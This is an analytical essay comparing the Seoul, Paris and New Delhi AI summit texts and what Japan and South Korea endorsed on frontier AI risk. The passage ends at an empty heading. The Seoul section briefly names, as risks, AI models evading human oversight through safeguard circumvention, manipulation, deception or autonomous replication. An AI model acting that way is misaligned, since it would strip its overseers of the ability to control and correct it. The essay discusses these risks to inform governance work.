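# Japan and South Korea at the Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 AI summits

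## What had Japan and South Korea agreed to before Paris?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to develop and govern artificial intelligence. Four have taken place: at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026. At each one, governments issued a declaration that was not legally binding. Japan and South Korea took part in all four, and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit.

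At Bletchley Park, governments talked mainly about the dangers of the most capable AI models. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi shifted the focus to adoption, investment and access. Japan and South Korea endorsed the main declaration at both later summits, but that doesn't show whether they accepted the shift or tried to keep attention on the dangers. The natural comparison is with what they had endorsed in Seoul, nine months before Paris.

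### The four summits

The United Kingdom convened the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the purpose was to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration there. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio of Japan and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attended online. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Kishida pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan had started.

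South Korea helped start widening the summ agenda beyond safety before Paris, when it co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online for less than two hours on the first day, under the title "Building on the AI Safety Summit: Towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", and ministers met in person on the second. Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean national security official, had told reporters that the hosts would "expand the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity on top of safety", according to The Korea Times (2024). Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had put forward the same three aims in a joint article, according to the Korea Economic Institute's review of the summit.

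France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French foreign ministry, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), listed three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. It divided the programme into public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

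India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Its theme was "welfare for all, happiness of all", according to the Indian prime minister's office in PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*. The organisers sorted the discussions into seven themes called Chakras. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists them as human capital, social inclusion, science, economic growth, shared AI resources, environmental resilience, and "Safe and Trusted AI". Before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, objected to making safety a separate Chakra and argued that it should be part of all of them.

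### Frontier AI and frontier safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The phrase entered summit language through the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which describes general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The frontier moves as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier during the Bletchley summit is far behind it now.

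Frontier safety is work to measure and limit severe harms from these models. Suppose a few people with little training want to make a dangerous pathogen. Published papers would help, but they would probably fail in the laboratory, because much of the necessary skill is never written down. A sufficiently capable model might diagnose each failure and suggest what to try next. Frontier safety work on this risk means testing how much the model actually helps, deciding how much help is too much, and building safeguards before release. The other standard cases are large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. The governments at Bletchley, including Japan's and South Korea's, saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

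Officials also use "AI safety" for real but much less severe problems, such as unreliable products, loss of privacy or unlabelled synthetic images. A minister who calls for "safe and trustworthy AI" may have only these in mind.

### What the two governments endorsed in Seoul

The strongest wording is in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which Japan, South Korea, 25 other countries and the European Union adopted at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The ministers recognised two kinds of capability from which "severe risks" could arise. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also be able, or inclined, to "evade human oversight" through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" without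 explicit human permission. The detail of this second passage is remarkable for a text backed by 27 countries, because loss of control was, and still is, the most disputed of the frontier risks.

The ministers also agreed to work on risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a point, set in advance by developers or governments, at which a model's risk counts as too high unless adequate safeguards are in place. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to find the level at which risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could produce it. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit. The UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, presented this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared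 thresholds for frontier AI.

The language is soft, since ministers only "plan" and have an "ambition", named no figure, and gave no one the job of writing the proposals. Still, it is specific enough for an outsider to check later. At the Paris summit, the UK institute and the OECD, the economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought experts together to discuss thresholds, which is much less than governments producing a set of proposals. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of that session on the OECD's AI site, mentions participants from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office.

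In the Seoul statement, ministers also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models built in their own jurisdictions, when those models could pose severe risks. They wanted their safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and testing guidelines, with methods that take account of different languages and cultures. The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity, including AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, low-power chips, access for small firms, and training in developing countries, so a government that wanted to discuss only adoption could also have cited it.

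The leaders had met the day before, in a smaller group of nine countries and the European Union. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) affirmed that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals" and recognised that organisations developing frontier AI have a particular responsibility. It did not mention biological weapons, escape from human oversight or thresholds. The substance on safety is in an annex on scientific cooperation, where the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed what its members might do together, from exchanging information about models' capabilities and risks to building evaluations.

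The Asia Business Daily reported that Yoon told the leaders in closing that they had raised the ministerial agreement from Bletchley to summit level. That is true of the three broad aims and the annex, but the wording on severe risks remained at ministerial level.

The third Seoul text belongs to companies. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them two South Korean firms, Naver and Samsung Electronics. No Japanese company was on that first list. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces (AGORA is an online archive of AI policy documents), each company undertook to do the following:

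- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit;
- set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and check how close its models come to them;
- explain how it will keep the risks below the thresholds;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot achieve that.

The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The companies agreed to take advice on them from their home governments where appropriate, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies. Among the original sixteen companies, South Korea had two to follow up with and Japan had none. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before Paris, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models,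 counted Samsung among the companies that had published a safety document in response to the commitments.

The two governments' representatives were much less pointed in their remarks in Seoul than in what they signed. According to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Kishida spoke in a video message of an urgent need for international governance to mitigate AI's risks and called the Seoul and Hiroshima efforts complementary. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Nishida Shoji, to the ministers' meeting. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that he introduced the Japanese safety institute and its aim of an interoperable standard for risk assessment.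 In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) named two dangers of AI, the digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised both closer cooperation among safety institutes and successful examples of low-power AI chips.

None of these records contains a remark about weapons or about models that escape oversight. Japanese and South Korean leaders had said little about frontier risk, so a bland speech in Paris or New Delhi would not be a retreat from their earlier statements.

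### The Hiroshima AI Process, the safety institutes and GPAI

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, while it chaired the G7, to work out common rules for generative AI. By that December the G7 had agreed on principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and a code of conduct for developers. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions as "voluntary guidance". The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* summarizes these actions, which range from risk identification, security controls and safety research to public reporting and technical standards. None sets a threshold at which a developer must stop, so the code overlaps with the Seoul commitments but does not replace them. In December 2024 the G7 finished a reporting framework for companies that follow the code and planned to start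 it as early as February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Countries outside the G7 can back the process through the Friends Group, which Kishida launched at an OECD meeting in May 2024, a few weeks before the Seoul summit. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* puts the initial membership at about 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 the group had 66, along with 38 partner organisations, according to its own figures. Both governments backed the process in Seoul, where the leaders supported putting the code into practice. It remains mainly a Japanese project. In *AI Diplomacy*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs pairs its work on governance with the aim of helping Japanese AI businesses expand abroad.

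An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Japan founded its institute in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, when South Korea still had none. Yoon promised the other leaders an institute that would be part of a global network, and his government planned to open it before the end of 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. Both countries now have institutes in the international network that grew out of the leaders' annex, and the network's members test models together.

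The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of 44 countries (as of early 2026) that works with the OECD. Japan hosts one of its expert support centres, in Tokyo. A workshop there drew more than 170 people from 41 countries, 44 per cent of them officials, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). South Korea co-chairs GPAI in 2026 with Singapore. The Indian organisers scheduled a GPAI council meeting for the last day of the New Delhi summit, so a South Korean official could expect to co-chair that meeting as well as attend the summit as a delegate.

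### Four tests

A signature is weak evidence of what a government wants or how involved it was. France and India both signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, including its passages on severe risks and thresholds, and then hosted the Paris and New Delhi summits, which turned to other subjects. Australia signed the leaders' declaration without taking part in the leaders' session. China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

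The way hosts prepare these texts weakens the evidence further. Ray argues that the host's commitment, resources and priorities determine how a summit turns out. A guest can press for changes to individual sentences but has to accept or refuse the whole document, and refusal offends the host. Most governments will sign a text that leaves out what they care about as long as it contains nothing they object to.

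It takes more than a list of signatories, then, to judge whether a government kept frontier safety on the agenda. Four tests together give a fair idea:

1. What does the text it signed say? The measure is Seoul: severe risks described concretely, thresholds, outside evaluation. Weaker wording counts against a government only a little, since every signatory shares it and the host probably drafted it.
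2. What did its delegates say? They choose their own words, so a speech is better evidence than a joint text. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is too vague to count. A sentence about weapons, loss of control or the testing of frontier models would count.
3. What did it propose or spend effort on? Proposals, side events, money and senior people are all scarce, and a government that spends them on frontier safety at a summit devoted to something else is paying for its view.
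4. What work did it continue outside the hall? A safety institute that goes on testing models for dangerous capabilities keeps the subject alive whatever the host has chosen to discuss. This deserves the most weight, provided that the tests really concern severe harms and not just the everyday quality of AI products.

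## What did the Paris and New Delhi declarations say about frontier risk?

The two declarations said very little about frontier risk. Neither contains the word "frontier" or a passage on weapons, loss of human control, risk thresholds or safety institutes. In Paris the signatories praised the earlier summits that had dealt with these subjects. The New Delhi declaration has no such reference, and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Japan and South Korea, which had endorsed detailed language on severe risks in Seoul, endorsed both declarations.

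Governments can't repeat every earlier promise in each declaration, so leaving one out doesn't always mean they have retreated from it. Nothing in the Paris or New Delhi text cancelled what they had agreed in Seoul. But the ministers in Seoul had planned work that was due by the Paris summit, so it is possible to check whether anyone reported on it there.

### The Paris statement

The French president's press office issued the statement on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. In this copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories affirm six priorities:

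- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation, without too much concentration in the market;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- better coordination of international governance.

Safety is in the second priority, as one adjective in a row of seven.

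Nine countries founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, which will support digital public goods and help countries with data, computing power, talent and finance. A footnote lists the founders: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Neither Japan nor South Korea is among them. The signatories also welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on the energy impact of AI, and recognised a need for a network of observatories on jobs. They described the talks on energy as a first for a summit, though the ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider energy use and low-power chips.

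None of the three actions concerns dangerous capabilities. The closest is the platform, whose fields of work include audit and transparency.

Apart from the list of priorities, safety comes up in three places. In the second paragraph, the signatories say they want AI to be human-centric, ethical, and "safe, secure and trustworthy". In the fourth, they call for a global reflection on AI governance that would cover safety among many other subjects, including sustainable development, humanitarian law, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. Only the fifth paragraph, which is three sentences long, is about safety itself. The signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They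 also promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity and to continue work on transparency.

That last sentence is the only one in the statement that uses the word "risks", and it refers to false or manipulated information. Online platforms also use "trust and safety" as the name for the departments that handle abuse, fraud and harmful content. The drafters may not have intended this narrower meaning, but the promises that follow the phrase fit it much better than they fit frontier safety.

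A government that wanted to continue the Seoul work could cite the second sentence, because every signatory had commended that work. To "note" the company commitments is weaker, since a government can note a promise without asking anyone to keep it.

The Paris statement looks worst when compared with the timetable ministers had set themselves in the AI Seoul Summit statement. They had aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds before Paris, and they wanted the final *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an independent review of the evidence on frontier risks, published by then too. The Paris text contains no proposals on thresholds, does not acknowledge that the deadline for them had passed, sets no new one, and does not mention the report. Japan and South Korea had both adopted the timetable and then signed the Paris text, but so had France, Germany, India and most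 of the other governments involved, so the failure was collective.

The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Either could take up frontier risks, but the signatories did not ask for this in the statement.

A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This limit can't explain why the statement doesn't mention weapons, because the governments in Seoul had kept to the same approach and still dealt with chemical and biological weapons. They were concerned that publicly available models could help non-state actors with such weapons, which has little to do with armies.

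### The draft of 7 February

The European Union had to settle its position before the summit opened, so its records include a near-final draft of the statement. The Council of the European Union (2025), where the member governments meet, circulated the draft on 7 February. According to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all delegations had already voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit.

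The draft has "XX countries" where the final text has "over 100 countries". The only substantive change is in the fourth paragraph, on governance, where the draft reads "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final text, the signatories only take note of "efforts and discussions related to international fora where AI governance is examined".

The deleted sentence probably refers to a working group that prepared the summit, co-chaired by Singh, an Indian official, and Verdier, a French official. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, which met for seven months to draw up a "cartography" of the field that included safety frameworks. So the late edit replaced an indirect link to a document that dealt partly with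 safety with something vaguer.

The paragraph on trust and safety is identical in the two versions, so delegations did not change it in the last four days. Neither Japan nor South Korea saved the reference to Seoul at the last minute, and nobody removed a passage on severe risks in Paris itself. If either government pressed for stronger language, it did so before 7 February.

### The New Delhi declaration

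India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the full New Delhi declaration with a list of the governments and organisations that endorsed it. The text has a preamble, seven short sections and a conclusion. Each section covers one of the seven Chakras, and nearly all follow the same pattern. The participants first explain why the subject matters, and then acknowledge one or two voluntary initiatives:

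- Democratizing AI resources: a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources.
- Economic growth and social good: the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another.
- Secure and trusted AI: the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note.
- Science: an International Network of AI for Science Institutions.
- Access for social empowerment: a platform for exchanging knowledge about AI adoption.
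- Human capital: guiding principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development.
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency: guiding principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

The short New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't require anyone to join anything. Participants "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic usage means they acknowledge them without necessarily approving them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) correctly reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

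The passage on secure and trusted AI is three sentences long. In the first, the participants say that trust in AI and its full social and economic benefits depend on systems that are secure, reliable and robust. In the second, they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The third introduces the Trusted AI Commons.

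The declaration comes closest to mentioning frontier risk in the phrase "potential security aspects." Read broadly, the phrase could include biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It could equally mean protecting AI systems from hackers, and the next clause, about security in AI systems, suggests this reading. Loss of human control is hard to fit under the phrase.

The passage also gives governments a smaller role than they had accepted in Seoul, where ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries, and a growing role in promoting outside evaluation. In New Delhi, the first measures listed are for industry to take, and governments are left to choose "appropriate" policy frameworks that don't hinder innovation.

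This Chakra was titled "Safe and Trusted AI" in the organisers' programme but "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration. The published text includes no explanation for the change. The words "safe" and "safety" appear nowhere in the document, which is unlikely to be an accident in a declaration about AI, though the title change alone could have been one.

The difference largely disappears in Japanese. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ニューデリー宣言（概要）* ("New Delhi Declaration: Summary") uses *anzen* for the third pillar, a word that ordinarily means "safe" but can also mean "secure". A Japanese official who read only the summary would think that the participants had promoted safe and trustworthy AI. The ministry did make clear that the resulting guidelines and principles are voluntary and non-binding.

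Press accounts have also made the New Delhi declaration sound stronger than it is. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the text contains neither. An agency report in The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that placed significant emphasis on frontier risks, and contrasts all three with New Delhi. The Paris statement doesn't support that grouping. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes a more gradual change, in which the conversation broadened through Seoul and Paris before it became "something quite different" in New Delhi. That is right about the breadth of the agenda, but on frontier risk the sharp break came between Seoul and Paris, and New Delhi removed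 the little that remained.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is the most obvious evidence for the view that New Delhi did something for safety. The declaration describes it as a collaborative platform of "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices" that everyone can use and adapt. A voluntary guidance note accompanies it.

The idea is sensible because a ministry in a country without a safety institute may have nobody who can test a chatbot before a hospital starts to use it. A free collection of tests, with instructions, would save that ministry months of work. The collection could also include benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

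Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he discussed what the Commons and the guidance note are for. Carnegie presents the interview as a correction to the view that India "left frontier risks behind", and the working group did produce more than the three sentences in the declaration.

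Still, an open repository suits some kinds of testing much better than others. Tests for bias, reliability or performance in Hindi can be public, but the most sensitive tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons often can't, because the questions and correct answers would help an attacker. Institutes and companies share that material privately, under agreements about who may see it. This is closer to what the Seoul ministers meant when they planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate". The declaration contains no such arrangement. It also does not specify who runs the platform, who pays for it or who would act if a test showed that a model was dangerous.

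Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, makes a different criticism in *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*. It considers the technical tools necessary but too narrow, and wants reforms that take account of social, institutional and legal conditions. The criticism is about who checks AI systems and how, and doesn't depend on whether frontier risk exists.

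### What the companies promised

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are separate from the governments' declaration. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented them at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Their name resembles that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, but the contents have almost nothing in common.

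The two New Delhi commitments are voluntary. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) gives Vaishnaw's wording of them. The first is to advance understanding of how people use AI in practice, through "anonymised and aggregated insights" that can inform policy on jobs, skills and economic change. Nolan explains that companies agreed to analyse and publish this data. The second is to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultural contexts, especially those of the Global South, so that models work well for people who don't use English.

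The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Seoul commitments as being about red lines, so a company could break its promise by releasing a model whose risks exceeded the threshold the company had set. The two New Delhi promises would allow that release as long as the company published usage data and tested the model in enough languages.

Multilingual evaluation has some bearing on severe harms. Much of the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests is in English, so a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with little training data. Testing for this in many languages is frontier safety work. The companies in New Delhi, however, promised to check whether AI "works effectively" across languages, which is a promise about quality. Under the published wording, the companies can decide whether to also check that safeguards hold in each language.

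*The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*, from the Washington consulting firm The Asia Group, lists eleven participants in the commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. None is Japanese or South Korean, but the list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, and a firm such as Naver or Samsung could have joined without much notice. The commitments contain nothing on severe risks, so signing them would have meant much less than Naver's and Samsung's signatures in Seoul did, and the absence of Japanese and Korean firms is not evidence against either country's interest in frontier safety.

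Reactions from people who work on AI risk were mixed. Nolan quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told her that risks from child safety to loss of control "were discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but did not make it into the official outcome.

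### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi compared

The table compares the three summits' texts. The Seoul column covers the ministers' statement, the leaders' declaration with its annex, and the company commitments. To keep the comparison fair to India, the New Delhi column also includes the company commitments.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None. The only specific risk is to information integrity | None. "Potential security aspects" is the nearest phrase |
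| Thresholds | Ministers plan proposals before Paris; companies set their own | None, and no report on the Seoul plan | None |
| Duties of developers | "Particular responsibility" for the safety of frontier models; companies promise safety frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model | No new duties. Signatories "note" the earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures"; companies promise usage data and multilingual evaluation |
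| Role of safety institutes | Share practices and evaluation datasets, work on testing guidelines, form a network | Not mentioned | Not mentioned. The Trusted AI Commons offers shared tools to everyone |
| Next steps | Threshold proposals and a final scientific report on risks, both before Paris | UN dialogue and scientific panel; four named conferences, none specifically on frontier safety | Continued cooperation, with no dates or named meetings |

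The row on safety institutes is the oddest one for Japan and South Korea. Leaders of both countries had backed the Seoul annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and both countries had their own institutes by the time of the Paris summit. They then signed the Paris and New Delhi declarations, neither of which mentions this work. A reference to the institutes would have been easy to request, since it would have required nothing of countries without one. Both governments can fairly be criticized for its absence, but only mildly, because they may have asked for it and failed to get it.

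The stated reasons for caring about safety also changed. The Seoul ministers wrote that it is "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from current and future frontier models. The Paris and New Delhi declarations argue that people must trust AI before economies can benefit from it. Both are good reasons, but a government that wants public trust will work on the failures that users notice, such as unreliable answers or faked videos. Hardly any users will notice that a model can help with a pathogen until somebody uses it for that.

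The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026). The New Delhi declaration leaves that summit no unfinished task on frontier risk, whereas Seoul left one for Paris.

### Who endorsed, and why the counts differ

Japan and South Korea are on every official list for both summits. In the final Paris statement, Japan is number 26 and the Republic of Korea is number 49, both on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and in the copy from the French president's office. On the New Delhi list from India's Ministry of External Affairs, Japan is number 42 and South Korea is number 77. The numbers follow alphabetical order.

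Accounts differ on the number of signatories, and for Paris this is mostly because they count different things. The Canadian page lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts only the 58 countries. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, published by HCAMag, a trade magazine for personnel managers, gives both 60 and 64.

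The higher number probably comes from the French copy. Its first 58 numbered entries are for countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia, which is on the Canadian list, is missing. Entries 59 to 64 are UNESCO, the United Nations, the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the OECD and the Council of Europe. The remaining entries, up to 73, are the Global Partnership on AI (under its French initials), research institutes, non-profits and one company, Hugging Face. The figure of 61 is harder to reconstruct. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses it for "countries and regional blocs", but counting those on either list gives a different total.

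Two other groups of countries are easy to confuse with the statement's signatories. One is the nine founders of the public-interest platform, named in a footnote to the French copy. The other is the supporters of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an earlier initiative with a name close to the statement's title, which the statement cites in its first paragraph. A country's absence from either group doesn't mean it refused to sign the statement.

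By 21 February, 86 countries and two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), had joined the New Delhi declaration, Daily Sabah reported. The Week named Japan and South Korea among these first 88. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, and the Japanese foreign ministry also counted 91 the next day. The Indian ministry's list now has 92 entries, 90 of them countries, so one more government must have joined later.

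## What does signing the Paris statement without the United States and the United Kingdom show?

Japan and South Korea signed the Paris statement even though the United States had rejected it. This shows some willingness to differ from a country they depend on for their defence, but it isn't evidence that they cared about frontier safety. The American vice president thought that other countries worried too much about safety, while the British government, which also refused to sign, thought that the statement dealt too lightly with security.

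### The American refusal

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign. HCAMag noted that week that Washington had issued no statement on the matter, and the Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, reported that it had declined to explain. Journalists have mostly looked for an explanation in Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to CyberScoop (2025), he opened with "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" and said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

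VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster, cited as the explanation a different passage, in which Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it. So he didn't reject international rules altogether, at least in that sentence.

The Paris statement was an odd target for this speech, since it regulates nothing. When the Council of the European Union approved it, its staff filed it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The Americans may have objected to particular words. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentions reports that they disliked the wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". Neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive" has much to do with frontier risk, so even the American refusal may not have been about safety in that sense.

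### The British refusal

The British government gave a reason for not signing and repeated it almost word for word for five months. On the day, a spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Vallance (2025) used the same wording on 26 February in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords. The question had also asked whether the government would suggest amendments, and he named none. In April, Baroness Kramer asked him in the Lords which words Britain had wanted to remove. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), a copy of the debate, records that he offered to write to her with "the precise details". In July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the wording in a written reply to a different peer who had asked about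 the refusal.

Taken at face value, this is a complaint that the Paris statement was too weak. Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, asked what the harder questions might be. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, listed hackers using AI to break into computer systems, AI agents escaping control, and terrorists getting help with biological weapons. Jung's list is very close to the list of severe risks from Seoul, but ministers never adopted it in public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar complaint, telling Carroll that the statement's only answer on how to achieve safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless".

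There are good reasons not to accept the British explanation in full. Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and the word "opportunity" is much closer to Vance's complaint than to Jung's. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) mentions speculation that Britain mainly wanted to side with the United States, which a Downing Street spokesman denied ("This isn't about the US"). UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, nevertheless welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Britain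 also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it wasn't boycotting the summit or its green agenda.

What we can infer about Japan and South Korea depends little on which account of Britain's refusal is right. If Britain meant what it said, a government could refuse the statement out of concern for security, and signing was not the pro-safety choice. If Britain was following Washington, its refusal is evidence of its relations with Washington, not of anything about the countries that signed.

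### What a signature can prove

Signing the Paris statement is evidence that a government is concerned about frontier safety only if concerned governments are more likely to sign than unconcerned ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of concerned governments would sign, and 85 per cent of unconcerned ones. An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that Japan was concerned would, after seeing it sign, raise that estimate only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51 per cent.

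The real percentages are unknown, but it's possible to ask what governments with different views would have done:

| View of the government | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety matters, and a weak text that commends Bletchley and Seoul is better than none | Signs | Probably signs, with less reason to | Raises severe risks in speeches; pays for testing |
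| Frontier safety matters, and a weak text is worse than none | Refuses | Refuses, since the text is weaker still | States in public what is missing |
| Frontier safety matters little; adoption and investment matter a lot | Signs | Signs | Talks about chips, energy and skills |
| International rules hold AI back | Refuses, or asks for changes | Signs if the text demands nothing | Speaks against regulation |

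Japan and South Korea signed both texts, so it is unlikely that either government shared Vance's view of international rules or thought a weak text worse than none. The signatures don't show whether a government worries about frontier safety or mainly wants investment. That is the important distinction, and only the last column shows it.

The signatures show some willingness to differ from Washington, but signing carried little risk. The statement was not binding, and 58 countries signed it, so neither Japan nor South Korea stood out. They may not have seen the decision as being about the United States. The EU's member governments had approved the text by 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. If Japan and South Korea also settled their positions before the summit, signing only meant that they kept to their decision when the United States declined to sign.

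### The other signatories

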